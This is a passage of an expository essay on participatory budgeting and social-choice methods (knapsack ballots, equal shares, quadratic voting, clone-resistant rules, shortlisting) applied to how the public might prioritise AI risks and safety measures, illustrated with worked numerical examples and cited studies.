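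### When honesty pays on a knapsack ballot

A limit on marks, like a limit on credits, gives people a reason to withhold support from likely winners. Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020) prove in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* that a knapsack ballot can remove this incentive. A participant then cannot get a better result by voting dishonestly, no matter how other people vote.

The proof assumes that the organisers can fund any part of a project and that they spend the whole budget. It also assumes that a participant's dissatisfaction is the sum of |w − w*| over all projects, where w is the amount they wanted for a project and w* is the amount it gets.

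This method counts votes dollar by dollar. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have $10 to divide. Ana wants $4 for audits, $5 for scam tests and $1 for a hotline. Ben wants $3, $5 and $2 for the same items, and Cara wants all $10 for the hotline. All three support the hotline's first dollar. The hotline's second dollar, the first three dollars for audits and all five for scam tests have two supporters each. No other dollar has more than one supporter, so the group funds these ten, giving $3 to audits, $5 to scam tests and $2 to the hotline.

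Suppose a voter moves one dollar on their ballot from a project they want to one they don't. This can change at most one dollar of the result. Any change either gives a dollar to a project they don't want or takes one from a project they do, so it doesn't help them.

The assumption about dissatisfaction is strong, since it makes every misplaced dollar equally bad. It does not fit someone who would give up both the hotline and the scam tests to secure the audits. The guarantee resembles Brams and Fishburn's for approval voting, which holds for people who see no difference among the options they accept. For people who value some dollars more than others, Goel and colleagues prove only the weaker result that such a person never needs to leave out a project that is already winning in order to back one they like less per dollar.

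The guarantee covers individuals but not groups. In another example from the paper, two of four people want a whole budget of $2 to go to one project. The third person wants $1 to go to each of two other projects, and the fourth wants the same for two more. Honest votes give the whole budget to the first project. If the third and fourth people instead both vote for the same two projects, one from each person's pair, those projects tie with the first and can win on a tie-break.

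Most safety work is also hard to fund partially, because half a test may be useless. Rey and Maly explain that when each project must be funded fully or not at all, funding projects in order of votes only approximately removes the incentive to vote tactically. If voters judge a result by how much money goes to projects they support, a voter can never gain more by lying than one extra project would give them.

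A rule that maximises a total can be worse, because a voter can gain by voting falsely. Suppose the budget is 6 and the rule maximises the money spent on supported projects, counting each project's cost once per supporter. One voter supports a project costing 6, another supports one costing 3, and a third supports three projects costing 1 each. The large project ties with the four smaller ones at 6 and wins the tie-break. If the third voter also falsely supports the project costing 3, the smaller projects win by 9 to 6, and that voter gets all three projects they wanted.

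### How prices change people's choices

*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) tested all six ballots on more than 1,800 people recruited online. Each person used one ballot in one of four elections in an imaginary city. Two elections had 10 projects and two had 20, and the budget was always 500,000.

K-approval took the least time to learn and fill in. People rated it significantly easier than every ballot except points. They also rated it highest for how well it captured their preferences, although its lead over knapsack and ranking by value was not significant. Rey and Maly point out that its advantage was not large. Ranking by value for money took the longest, and people found it the hardest.

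However, people using k-approval saw no prices, and their ballot was easier partly because they did not have to weigh costs. Someone choosing five safety tests may also feel that the ballot captures their preferences well until they learn that one of the five would use up the whole budget.

Real elections give better evidence of how prices affect votes. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, studied votes on a platform Stanford University runs for cities. In 17 elections, some voters filled in both a k-approval and a knapsack ballot. The projects they picked with k-approval were significantly more expensive on average than those they picked with knapsack in 13 elections, and significantly cheaper in two. The difference averaged 4.1% of the budget.

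However, people did not consistently give up the most expensive project they wanted. The most expensive project on each ballot cost significantly more with k-approval in five elections and with knapsack in five others. People seem to have economised mainly on their other choices.

Some of this is arithmetic, because a person who chooses a large project has room in the budget only for small ones. To check this, Gelauff and Goel used rankings from 31 elections to work out what each person would have picked with four marks and what they would have picked within the budget. The four-mark ballots had a significantly higher average cost in 18 elections, even though both sets of ballots came from the same rankings. Seeing the budget also seems to matter, since in six of eight elections people chose significantly cheaper projects on a real knapsack ballot than their own rankings implied.

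Cheaper choices are not necessarily better. Goel and colleagues tried to test quality by asking voters which of two projects would bring the community more benefit per dollar. They scored each set of winners by the share of these comparisons that agreed with it minus the share that disagreed. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the knapsack winners scored 0.40 and the k-approval winners 0.30, with standard errors of about 0.02. In Boston, the scores were 0.26 and 0.20, with standard errors of nearly 0.05, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The test also favours knapsack, because both the comparisons and the knapsack ballot draw voters' attention to cost.

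The extra effort seems manageable on a short list. In Boston, with ten projects on the ballot, the median voter took 61 seconds for k-approval in 2015 and 86 seconds for knapsack in 2016, when knapsack was the official ballot. Across 121 ballots, Gelauff and Goel found that the abandonment rate was about four percentage points higher where knapsack was used, but cities that choose knapsack may recruit different voters. When the platform randomly assigned second ballots, fewer people abandoned knapsack than ranking. Goel and colleagues consider knapsack impractical for a large number of projects, which could be a problem for a list of 24 measures.

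An organiser can avoid some of that difficulty by asking for a ranking. In Boston's 2016 vote, about 90% of voters ranked four projects by value for money on paper ballots. Goel and colleagues converted these rankings into knapsack ballots by selecting projects from the top of each list until the money ran out. The winners were the same as on the digital ballots.

### Greedy selection and equal shares

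Cities almost always choose the winning projects by greedy selection. They rank the projects by votes and fund them from the top until the budget runs out, usually skipping any that cost more than the money left.

Suppose 100 people share a budget of 100 and every project costs 20. Sixty people back five projects against cyberattacks, and the other 40 back five projects against discrimination. Greedy selection funds all five cyberattack projects because each has 60 votes, which leaves no money for the projects that 40% of the voters backed.

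The Method of Equal Shares, which Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron devised, gives each person an equal share of the budget, here 1. A project can go ahead only if its supporters can pay for it, and the rule starts with the one that costs each supporter least. A cyberattack project costs each of its 60 supporters 0.33, while a discrimination project would cost each of its 40 supporters 0.50. The rule therefore funds three cyberattack projects first, which use up their supporters' shares. The other 40 people then pay for two discrimination projects, so the number of projects each group gets is proportional to its size.

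With points instead of ticks, people pay in proportion to their support. If person i gives project p a value of uᵢ(p) and has bᵢ left, the rule finds the price q at which

c(p) = the sum over all i of min(q × uᵢ(p), bᵢ)

where c(p) is the project's cost. It funds the project with the lowest q, deducts the payments and repeats. The minimum ensures that nobody pays more than they have left.

A group's share of the budget does not always cover a whole number of projects. If the groups had 70 and 30 members, the first could afford three projects and the second could afford one, and each would have 10 left. The organiser then needs another rule for spending the remaining 20. Greedy selection would fund a fourth cyberattack project. Fairstein and colleagues instead treat everyone as placing a tiny value on every project, which here would fund a second discrimination project. The organiser should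 choose this rule before seeing the votes.

Equal shares can fund work on neglected risks that approval voting tends to miss. If 15 of the 100 people worry that software will wrongly cut off disability benefits, their combined 15% of the money can pay for a project costing up to 15, even if nobody else marks it. But the method can also leave an expensive project unfunded when most people want it. Sixty supporters cannot pay for a test costing 70, so a large study of catastrophic risks could lose to several small projects with fewer supporters each.

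Fairstein and colleagues found that the winners under equal shares hardly changed when they switched ballot formats or counted only a quarter to a half of the voters. Greedy selection was much less stable, except with knapsack ballots in some elections. The stability of equal shares is encouraging for a survey with a small sample. However, equal shares rarely funded expensive projects in the experiment, and some of its stability may come from that, because a rule that always funded the cheapest projects would pick the same winners however people voted.

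Equal shares also gives people a reason to vote tactically. A voter who leaves a sure winner off their ballot pays nothing toward that project and has more left for others. Rey and Maly explain that no rule can prevent all such tactics while guaranteeing even a weak form of proportional representation.

Aarau combined equal shares with its points ballot. Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that 1,703 people voted on 33 projects with a budget of 50,000 Swiss francs. Pournaras, who advocates such methods, lists a larger number of winning projects as one of their benefits. That number is weak evidence of quality, since any rule that favours cheap projects will fund more projects.

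### Winterthur's two kinds of judgement

The Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, Switzerland, is a group of residents, invited by lot, who distribute a foundation's money to local cultural projects. In 2024, some members were unsure whether to support what they liked or what would be good for the city. In *Komitee Equal Shares*, Yang and Scheurer (2025) describe a process they helped design, which the committee used in 2025 to separate these two criteria.

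The 38 members first agreed on eight aims, such as arousing curiosity and supporting newcomers to the cultural scene, and gave each a weight. They also decided to split the budget evenly between the aims and their own votes. On decision day, small groups each judged projects against one aim and awarded them points. Each member then divided 20 points among at least three projects they personally preferred. The software allocated part of the budget to each member and each aim, with larger amounts for the more heavily weighted aims. It also produced a receipt for each project showing which of these allocations had paid for it.

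The process funded 43 of 121 projects at an average cost of 8,812 francs. Greedy selection would have funded 35 projects using only the individual votes, or 33 using only the groups' points. Yang and Scheurer also scored each set of projects on the eight aims. The actual winners scored 86.0, compared with 71.0 and 68.5 for the two greedy sets. These scores are totals, and all three sets averaged about 2 per project, so most of the gain came from funding more projects. The published algorithm picks the affordable project with the strongest support instead of the one with the lowest price, so the results are not a clean test of standard equal shares.

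Members saw the groups' points before they voted, so the two kinds of judgement were not independent. Each standard deviation of extra support from other groups nearly tripled the odds that a member would give a project points. Members also gave less support to projects that the groups had supported more than the members' early ratings would predict. One member reported dropping every project that already had very high group votes, the tactic that equal shares rewards.

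A project's cost had no detectable effect on individual votes. Yang and Scheurer suggest that members trusted the algorithm to handle the budget, but one participant thought some people did not realize that smaller projects needed fewer points. In a survey afterwards, 30 of 32 respondents were at least fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part, although several said they did not fully understand the calculation.

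An exercise on AI could separate the same two tasks, with the public deciding which harms matter most and small groups with expert help judging which measures would reduce them. People would need to vote before seeing the groups' judgements, as Yang and Scheurer recommend where independence matters. Otherwise, their votes may partly reflect what the experts said.

### Putting a price on AI measures

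There seems to be no published case of participatory budgeting for AI safety or for public spending on AI. The closest work has other aims. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists eight participatory AI projects, including Collective Constitutional AI and WeBuildAI. In WeBuildAI, civic groups and officials helped design a way of allocating resources. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses language models to extend lay people's evaluations of AI scenarios and policy measures to more cases. *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (2025) examines the use of AI to help run participatory budgeting.

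Participatory budgeting can be used for more than parks and playgrounds. *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) defines it as dividing any resource, such as money or time, and includes research grants among its uses. An AI safety grant programme would be a natural first use, since applicants already request specific amounts of money and the funder already has a budget. A developer could also let stakeholders divide a fixed amount of staff time among candidate tests.

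Even there, costs and effects are uncertain. A city knows roughly what a playground costs and what residents will get, but a safety test may take twice as long as planned and find nothing. Suppose one test costs $100,000 and has an 80% chance of exposing a serious flaw, while another costs $50,000 and has a 30% chance. If the flaws are equally serious, the first test is better value for money (8 percentage points per $10,000, compared with 6). If the first test's chance is actually 50%, it yields only 5 points per $10,000, and the second is better value. Voters have no way to judge such probabilities, and experts may not agree on them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* notes that even the EU's AI Act does not specify which measures against a risk are adequate.

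An independent audit may reduce discrimination, fraud and privacy violations at once. People with different worries can all support it, which is a reason to put measures on the ballot instead of risks. However, two measures may do the same job. If each of two tests catches 80% of scam messages and their mistakes are unrelated, using both catches 96%. The second test adds only 16 percentage points, but a rule that counts votes for each measure separately may fund both because both are popular.

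Other measures work only together. A whistleblower hotline achieves little without staff to investigate the reports. Aziz and Shah describe such interdependent projects as an open research challenge. An organiser can handle the obvious cases by offering the hotline and the investigators as one package, and by letting people choose only one of two similar tests. But this gives whoever writes the list more influence over the result.

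Laws present a different problem, because they may cost a government little money but take a great deal of political effort. If a ban on certain AI systems counts as free, a participant can add it to any knapsack ballot without giving anything up. Laws would then win majority support as easily as risks do on an approval ballot. A budget in money also leaves out the burden on other people, such as companies that have to delay a product and users who have to wait for it.

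### Whether rough costs are good enough

Organisers could address these problems by putting each measure in a rough cost band, such as small, medium or large, and using the time of a regulator's staff as the budget. Laws would then count against the budget too. Aziz and Shah's model allows several budgets at once, so a ballot could limit both money and staff time, although they note that real exercises have so far limited only money.

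An invented example can test this. Suppose a regulator has 20 months of staff time and the public has voted on five measures:

| Measure | Support | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme for reporting incidents | 78% | Medium (4 to 8 months) |
| Test for scam messages | 74% | Medium (4 to 8 months) |
| Draft law on red lines | 70% | Large (10 to 20 months) |
| Guidance on hiring software | 66% | Small (1 to 3 months) |
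| Public register of AI systems | 62% | Small (1 to 3 months) |

If the regulator uses the middle of each band, greedy selection picks the reporting scheme and the scam test, which together take 12 months. Adding the law, which needs 15 months, would exceed the limit, so the regulator skips it and selects the guidance and the register. If the true time for each measure is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band, independently of the others, the same four measures are selected in about 98% of cases, so rough figures are good enough here.

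Putting a measure in the wrong band matters far more. If the law belongs in the medium band, its chance of winning rises from less than 1% to 83%, even though no one changes their vote. The law's band is also the hardest to choose. Staff can use the last time they wrote guidance to estimate how long it will take, but the work of passing a law depends on who opposes it.

The result of the vote may change the effort needed to pass a law. Strong public support for red lines could make a law easier to pass, whereas votes for a playground do not make it cheaper to build. An organiser could publish the winning measures for each effort band the law might fall into, so that politicians can see at what level of effort the public's choice would change. Whoever sets the bands has considerable power, since an agency that dislikes a measure can keep it off the list of winners by placing it in a high band.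 The estimates should therefore come from someone with no stake in the result, and participants should be able to challenge them before the vote.

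## How the ballot and the list of options change the result

Whoever assigns a measure to a cost band can change which measures win, and so can whoever chooses the ballot or writes the list of options. An invented example isolates these effects by keeping everyone's opinions fixed. Suppose 100 people consider fraud, job loss, weapons and discrimination, and all of them approve of action on all four. With 30 credits each, they cast these quadratic votes:

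| People | Fraud | Job loss | Weapons | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 45 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

For a participatory budget of 10, one project against each risk is available, at costs of 4, 10, 4 and 2 respectively. Each person expects benefits in proportion to their votes. The four methods give these results:

| Method | Fraud | Job loss | Weapons | Discrimination | Outcome |
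|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting (marks) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Four-way tie |
| Quadratic voting (votes) | 310 | 390 | 155 | 55 | Job loss first |
| Pairwise comparison (average win rate) | 85% | 81.7% | 33.3% | 0% | Fraud first |
| Knapsack ballot (supporters) | 55 | 45 | 55 | 55 | All funded except job loss |

### The assumption behind each result

Approval voting produces a tie because all four risks meet everyone's threshold for approval. If people marked only the risks to which they gave at least three votes, job loss would beat fraud by 100 marks to 55. If they marked only those with at least four votes, fraud would win by 55 to 45.

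Quadratic voting puts job loss first because it counts the size of each preference. The 55 people each give fraud one more vote than job loss, for a total of 55, while the other 45 each give job loss three more votes than fraud, for a total of 135, so job loss wins by 80. This assumes that a vote reflects the same strength of concern on every ballot. But the 45 may fear job loss no more than the 55 do, and may give it more votes only because they care less about the other three risks.

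The result also depends on people voting sincerely. If everyone expected a close race between fraud and job loss, each person might cast all five votes for the one they preferred and none for the other. Fraud would then win by 275 to 225, which is the head count of 55 to 45 multiplied by five.

Pairwise comparison ignores how strong a preference is, so fraud beats job loss by 55 to 45. Because both beat weapons and discrimination every time, fraud also has the higher average win rate.

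On the knapsack ballot, the job-loss project costs 10, which is the whole budget. The 55 people expect a benefit of 7 from the three cheaper projects and 3 from the job-loss project, so they choose the cheaper three. The other 45 expect 3 from the cheaper projects and 5 from the job-loss project, so they choose the job-loss project. If it cost 4 instead, all 100 people would choose both the fraud and job-loss projects, and nobody would choose the weapons project.

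An organiser who tries several methods on the same opinions can effectively pick the winner. Committing to one method before voting opens removes the temptation to do this.

### Adding a near-copy

Now suppose the organiser adds "unemployment caused by AI" to the list, and everyone ranks it immediately below job loss. The average win rates become:

job loss: (45 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 86.3%

fraud: (55 + 55 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 77.5%

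Job loss now ranks first, although fraud still beats it by 55 to 45. The second job-loss entry gives job loss an opponent it always beats, while giving fraud a second close contest. If people had chosen evenly between the two job-loss entries, job loss would have scored only 73.8% and fraud would have stayed ahead.

Borda scores give the same order as average win rates. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that adding enough copies of a losing option can reverse any Borda win, provided at least one voter ranks that option above the winner. For example, if the only options are fraud and job loss, and 99 of 100 people rank fraud higher, adding 99 copies of job loss, each ranked just below the original, makes job loss win. That many obvious copies are unlikely in a well-moderated survey, but a list of 136 statements can easily contain several versions of the same worry.

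Under quadratic voting, ten votes for one risk use 100 credits, while five votes for each of two copies use only 50. If people see the copy as a separate concern, about as serious as the original, and keep their votes proportional to their concerns, each job-loss entry gets about 311 votes and fraud gets 259. A developer who can afford two safety tests would have chosen job loss and fraud before the copy was added, but would now choose job loss twice. If people see the two entries as one concern and divide their job-loss votes between them, each entry gets 195 votes and fraud wins with at least 310.

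Georgescu and colleagues describe quadratic voting as unaffected by adding copies of an option, but their proof assumes that votes on the other options stay the same. People who have already spent all their credits can support a new option only by taking credits from another.

Plain approval voting is safer here. The copy gets 100 marks and nobody else's total changes, although it could still take a place on a shortlist. A limit on marks removes that protection:

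| Marks allowed | Original list | List with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud 55, job loss 45 | Fraud 55, job loss 45, copy 0 |
| 2 | Fraud 100, job loss 100 | Job loss 100, fraud 55, copy 45 |
| 3 | Fraud, job loss and weapons 100 each | Fraud, job loss and copy 100 each, weapons 0 |

When each voter has three marks, weapons fall from universal support to none because everyone gives a mark to the duplicate option instead. The Delphi study had a milder version of this problem, because an expert worried about false information, disinformation and the loss of consensus reality could use all three choices on those overlapping categories.

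### How finely to divide the list

The way categories are divided can distort a result even when none of them are near-copies. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) found, across several kinds of task, that people dividing a limited resource tend to spread it evenly over whatever options the organiser lists. A category therefore tends to receive more of the resource in total when it is split into three.

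Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* by asking people how a university should distribute financial aid among income groups. Their answers depended on where the researchers drew the boundaries between groups. Williams et al. (2020) report that the effect remained strong even when participants saw both sets of boundaries. A note explaining that the categories are arbitrary may therefore not be enough to prevent this effect.

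*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports a similar bias in estimates of probability. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible. The same bias could have affected the Delphi study's severity estimates. An expert with no idea what to expect might put 20% on each of the five levels of harm, and the panel's estimate of catastrophe for dangerous capabilities was close to that, at 21.5%. The panel did not simply spread its answers evenly, but a scale with two catastrophic levels and three milder ones might have produced higher estimates of catastrophe.

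A simple model shows how splitting one risk into several entries can raise its total points. Suppose someone thinks job loss deserves 30 of 100 points, but starts from an even split across the list and moves only halfway towards that view. On a list of four risks, job loss starts at 25 points and ends at 27.5. If the organiser replaces it with separate entries for office, factory and creative work, the list has six entries, and the three job-loss entries start at 50 points in total and end at 40.

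*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* develops a model of this kind to estimate and correct the distortion. In the example, an organiser could give each list to a random half of the participants. The starting points differ by 25 points and the answers by 12.5, which implies that people moved halfway from their starting point to their undistorted answer, and that this answer would be 30. Real participants will not all adjust by the same amount, so the corrected figure would be an estimate.

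Combining categories has the opposite effect in quadratic voting. Someone who casts three votes on fraud and four on discrimination spends 25 credits. If the organiser merges the two risks, the same credits buy five votes instead of seven.

In participatory budgeting, how organisers divide projects can change the result even when the total cost and benefit stay the same. Suppose the job-loss project consists of a small programme costing 2 and a large one costing 8, each providing half the benefit. If the organisers list them separately, all 100 people choose the small programme along with the fraud and weapons projects. The group that originally rejected action on job loss now supports some of it, and the discrimination project loses its funding.

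Researchers have developed formal tests for how merging or splitting options affects the result. A rule satisfies "merging monotonicity" if combining several winning projects into one produces a project that also wins, assuming that the costs and each person's support add up. *Participatory Budgeting with Cumulative Votes* (2020) proves that greedy selection by total support passes this test, while several more elaborate rules fail it. Another rule picks the set of projects that does most for the worst-off voter. *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* proves that this rule passes when each voter approves either all the merged projects or none of them. If organisers split a winning project, at least one of the parts still wins under this rule.

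### Compound and ambiguous wording

Suppose 40 people put job loss first, 30 put fraud first and 30 put discrimination first. If each person has one vote, job loss wins. But if the organiser combines the other two into "fraud and discrimination", the combined option can win by 60 to 40, though a developer still cannot tell which of the two to work on. Real support rarely adds up this neatly, because people may interpret a combined statement differently from its parts.

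On an approval ballot, combining two statements into one may raise or lower support. If 80% of people approve of each statement, between 60% and 80% approve of both, and between 80% and 100% approve of at least one. The combined statement could therefore get anywhere from 60% to 100% approval, depending on how much the two groups of supporters overlap and whether people think they must agree with both parts to approve it.

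Even a short statement about one risk can mean different things to different people. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures this ambiguity by asking people whether a policy permits particular cases. If x is the share of judgements that the policy permits a case, that case scores 4x(1 − x). An even split scores 1, a nine-to-one split scores 0.36 and unanimity scores 0. The policy's ambiguity is the average score across all the cases.

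Dong and colleagues applied this measure to statements from four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. The more ambiguous statements did not get more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment on finding common ground, fewer participants strongly agreed with ambiguous statements, and more agreed slightly or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed little.

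These results weaken the idea that organisers can create consensus by keeping a statement vague. However, Dong and colleagues used a language model to simulate the people judging the cases. In a test on 20 university speech policies, its scores correlated with human judges' scores at only 0.48. The researchers also did not compare precise and vague versions of the same statement. An organiser could do so by showing each version to half the participants.

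### Rules that resist duplicates

Social choice theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes a rule as independent of clones if adding many similar alternatives does not change the result. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) identifies three rules that meet this standard.

Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. Ranked Pairs starts with the largest head-to-head majority and works down, ignoring any result that would create a cycle. The Schulze method compares options through chains of majority wins and rates each chain by its weakest majority. All three choose fraud in the worked example, with or without the copy of job loss.

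Ranked Pairs can also settle the earlier cycle among weapons, fraud and bias. It first accepts fraud's 68 to 32 win over bias, then weapons' 67 to 33 win over fraud. Bias's 65 to 35 win over weapons would complete the cycle, so the rule leaves it out and weapons rank first.

Ranked Pairs and Schulze need only head-to-head totals, so an organiser could apply them to pairwise choices, whereas instant runoff needs a ranking from each person. But both pairwise methods need reliable totals for every important pair, which would be difficult to collect for a list of 136 statements.

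Real options are seldom perfect clones, and the guarantee disappears when even a few people separate them. Delemazure proves that, with four or more options, all three rules can fail however small the share of such people. A version of his example for instant runoff has 101 voters:

| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Scams | Fraud | Bias | Weapons |
| 24 | Fraud | Scams | Bias | Weapons |
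| 24 | Weapons | Scams | Fraud | Bias |
| 25 | Bias | Weapons | Scams | Fraud |
| 2 | Scams | Weapons | Fraud | Bias |
| 2 | Fraud | Weapons | Scams | Bias |

All but four people rank scams and fraud next to each other. Weapons have the fewest first-place votes, so the rule eliminates them first and transfers their 24 votes to scams. It eliminates bias next, and scams win. If the organiser removes fraud from the list as a duplicate, the rule eliminates bias first. Its votes then go to weapons, which beat scams by 51 to 50. If the organiser removes scams instead, weapons beat fraud, also by 51 to 50.

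Such reversals seem to be uncommon in practice. Delemazure examined 2,581 votes in which five people ranked four statements that an AI system had written to express the group's shared position. He looked at pairs of statements that four of the five people had ranked next to each other. If a win for one statement in the pair counts as a win for the other, removing either one left the result unchanged in 85% of cases under instant runoff, 83% under Ranked Pairs and 71% under Borda. In Scottish local elections, the figures were 94%, 94% and 84%. Resistant rules therefore help, but an organiser should still look for duplicates.

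Another approach gives less weight to options that resemble others. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) developed it in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* for the pairwise choices that companies use to train chatbots. They prove that near-duplicates can substantially change the scores from a standard version of the Bradley-Terry model. Their remedy places all possible options on a map and weights each listed option by the area closer to it than to any other listed option. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight that one would have had.

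In a demonstration, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and also simulated the people judging them. The standard method gave romance the highest average score, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method gave almost the same scores with and without the near-copies. Because the judges were simulated and the researchers created the imbalance deliberately, the demonstration does not show how often duplicates cause problems in real data.

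The weighted method also assumes that people value near-copies almost equally and so choose between them about evenly. Suppose that, in the worked example, each job-loss entry gets half the normal weight and each option counts as tied with itself. Fraud then scores 76.3%, the same as without the copy. If people choose evenly between the two job-loss entries, each scores 73.8% and fraud wins. But if everyone prefers the original job-loss entry to its copy, the original scores 80% and still comes first. Merging the entries before the vote avoids this problem.

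### Deciding what reaches the ballot

Organisers often have to cut the list as well as merge duplicates. Cambridge, Massachusetts, received more than 1,300 proposals in one round of participatory budgeting and put 20 to a vote. Rey, Endriss and de Haan (2020), in *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting*, propose formal rules for this stage. One rule groups similar projects and keeps a representative project from each group. Another gives priority to proposals from people with few or no projects on the shortlist.

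Grouping similar proposals prevents one topic from filling the ballot, but may leave some participants with none of their proposals on it. Giving priority to underrepresented participants solves that problem, but the ballot may then include several versions of the same idea. For a survey that aims to compare AI risks, grouping is probably the better starting point, provided that rare concerns keep their own groups.

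Both rules let people manipulate the shortlist. In an example from Rey and colleagues, five people have the budget for three projects of equal cost. Everyone's favourite is a project that only one of them has thought of. If that person proposes it, it wins alongside two projects they don't want. If they don't propose it, the others use their spare votes on that person's second and third choices, and both win. An advocacy group could similarly leave a popular measure off its submission to help its other proposals.

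Software could reduce the work of shortlisting, but may make the list more conventional. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3, on six votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. Asking the models to pick the most popular projects worked little better than chance. Their predictions improved when the researchers asked them to predict each project's vote count and gave them the results of similar projects from the previous vote. With that information, Mistral put roughly 70% to 78% of pairs of projects in the right order.

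That accuracy may help staff decide which proposals to read first, but it is not enough to reject any automatically. Zambrano and colleagues warn that a shortlist long enough to keep every winner might be almost as long as the full list. They also tested the models only on projects that had already passed each city's own selection.

Predicting popularity from past votes favours familiar ideas. Zambrano and colleagues note that a project the city has already funded would score well even though nobody needs to build it again. On a list of AI risks, the same bias would lower the scores of new dangers and harms to small groups. Using software to find duplicates is safer than using it to predict winners, because staff can check a proposed match by reading the two entries.

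### Checks before and after the vote

Organisers should merge duplicates before voting, since they can't fully undo the effects afterwards. In the quadratic voting example where people treated the copy as a separate concern, an organiser could add each person's credits on the two job-loss entries and take the square root of the total. That would remove the extra votes people got by splitting their credits. But the copy had already drawn credits away from fraud, so job loss would lead by about 440 votes to 259, compared with 390 to 310 on the original list.

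*Policy Central* (2026), a study of duplicate and conflicting police policies, provides a simple test for merging options. Two passages are redundant if one can be removed because the other covers its content, and only similar if both must stay. Under this test, "job loss" and "unemployment caused by AI" would merge, while "fraud using cloned voices" and "harassment using cloned voices" would stay separate.

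Similar wording alone is a poor reason to merge two entries. The system described in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares the text of two policies only if they record the same position and affect the same people. This prevents it from merging a proposal with its opposite. However, an organiser who kept a separate entry for every affected group could end up with five entries for job loss and one for fraud. It is better to keep two entries separate only if they would lead to different actions. If a developer would build the same test for both, they belong together.

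After the vote, organisers can recalculate the result, leaving out one option at a time. In the worked example with the copy, removing either weapons or discrimination leaves job loss with the highest average win rate. Removing either job-loss entry puts fraud first, so job loss leads only when both entries are on the list. If people gave complete rankings or pairwise results, this check needs no new data. It is harder with limited marks or a knapsack ballot, because nobody knows what people would have chosen instead. Organisers can then give a small random group a ballot without the suspect entry and compare the results.

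Organisers should also publish what they excluded or reworded, with reasons. *Collective Constitutional AI* set its moderation criteria in advance and edited some statements for clarity, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users". That edit seems harmless, but readers can judge such changes only if they see both versions. This matters even more when moderators remove a whole position, as the 2023 survey's moderators did with calls to stop AI.

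To test whether the exclusions mattered, an organiser could pick 20 excluded statements at random and have a separate sample of people compare them with the leading ones. If none of the 20 does well enough to join the leaders, it is unlikely that more than about 14% of the excluded statements would have done so. With 850 exclusions, that could still be more than 100 statements, so testing more than 20 would be worthwhile.

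## Turning public priorities into decisions about AI

Once the list of options is sound, the best method depends on the decision that the result has to guide:

| Decision | Suitable method | What the decision-maker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting rules most people accept | Approval voting, with separate results for each group | The rules that pass a cut-off fixed in advance |
| Choosing which risks to test first | Pairwise comparison, or k-approval with one mark per available test | A leading group of risks |
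| Dividing money or staff time | Knapsack or points ballot, counted by equal shares | A set of measures that fits the budget |
| Setting limits that protect every group | A median for a number, a veto for an option | A limit, or a shorter list of options |

Quadratic voting could also be used to choose among AI risks, but nobody has yet shown that it ranks them more reliably than simpler ballots.

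Bachmann and colleagues link decisions in AI development to problems that social choice theorists have already studied. For example, they link safety thresholds to medians. Suppose five stakeholders must set the largest acceptable gap between the rates at which a hiring filter rejects men and women. They say 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10 percentage points, so the median is 4, and it would still be 4 if the person who said 10 had said 40. Someone who wants the limit as close as possible to their own figure gains nothing by exaggerating.

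But if the two people who named 1 and 2 are the only ones who will face the filter, the other three have set the limit for them. An organiser could instead take the median within each affected group and adopt the strictest median. Individuals would still have no reason to exaggerate. But a small group could decide for everyone, so this rule suits limits on serious harm better than routine settings.

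Bachmann and colleagues also treat writing a constitution for a model as a multi-winner election, in which people choose a fixed number of winners from a longer list. They note that Collective Constitutional AI offered no formal guarantees about whose principles would be included. Under a proportional rule, 8% of participants could choose about six of 75 principles if they agreed on which ones they wanted. The drawback is that a model has to follow all 75 principles at once, and principles chosen by different groups may conflict in a way that parks funded by different groups of residents do not.

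For ruling out unacceptable designs, Bachmann and colleagues suggest the proportional veto, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. If n people consider m options, a group of k people can strike out

⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Suppose 100 people consider five systems for checking disability benefit claims. A group of 25 can strike out one (5 × 25/100 is 1.25, which rounds up to 2), and the other 75 can strike out three, leaving one system. A group of 15 cannot strike out any, even if they are the people who live on the benefits.

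Small groups therefore need some limits that no vote can remove. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a civil society request for bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulative design, among other uses. A government could adopt bans like these on human rights grounds and hold votes only on the remaining issues. People will disagree about which uses to ban, and a legislature or court is better placed to settle this than a survey.

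### What the public can judge and what needs expertise

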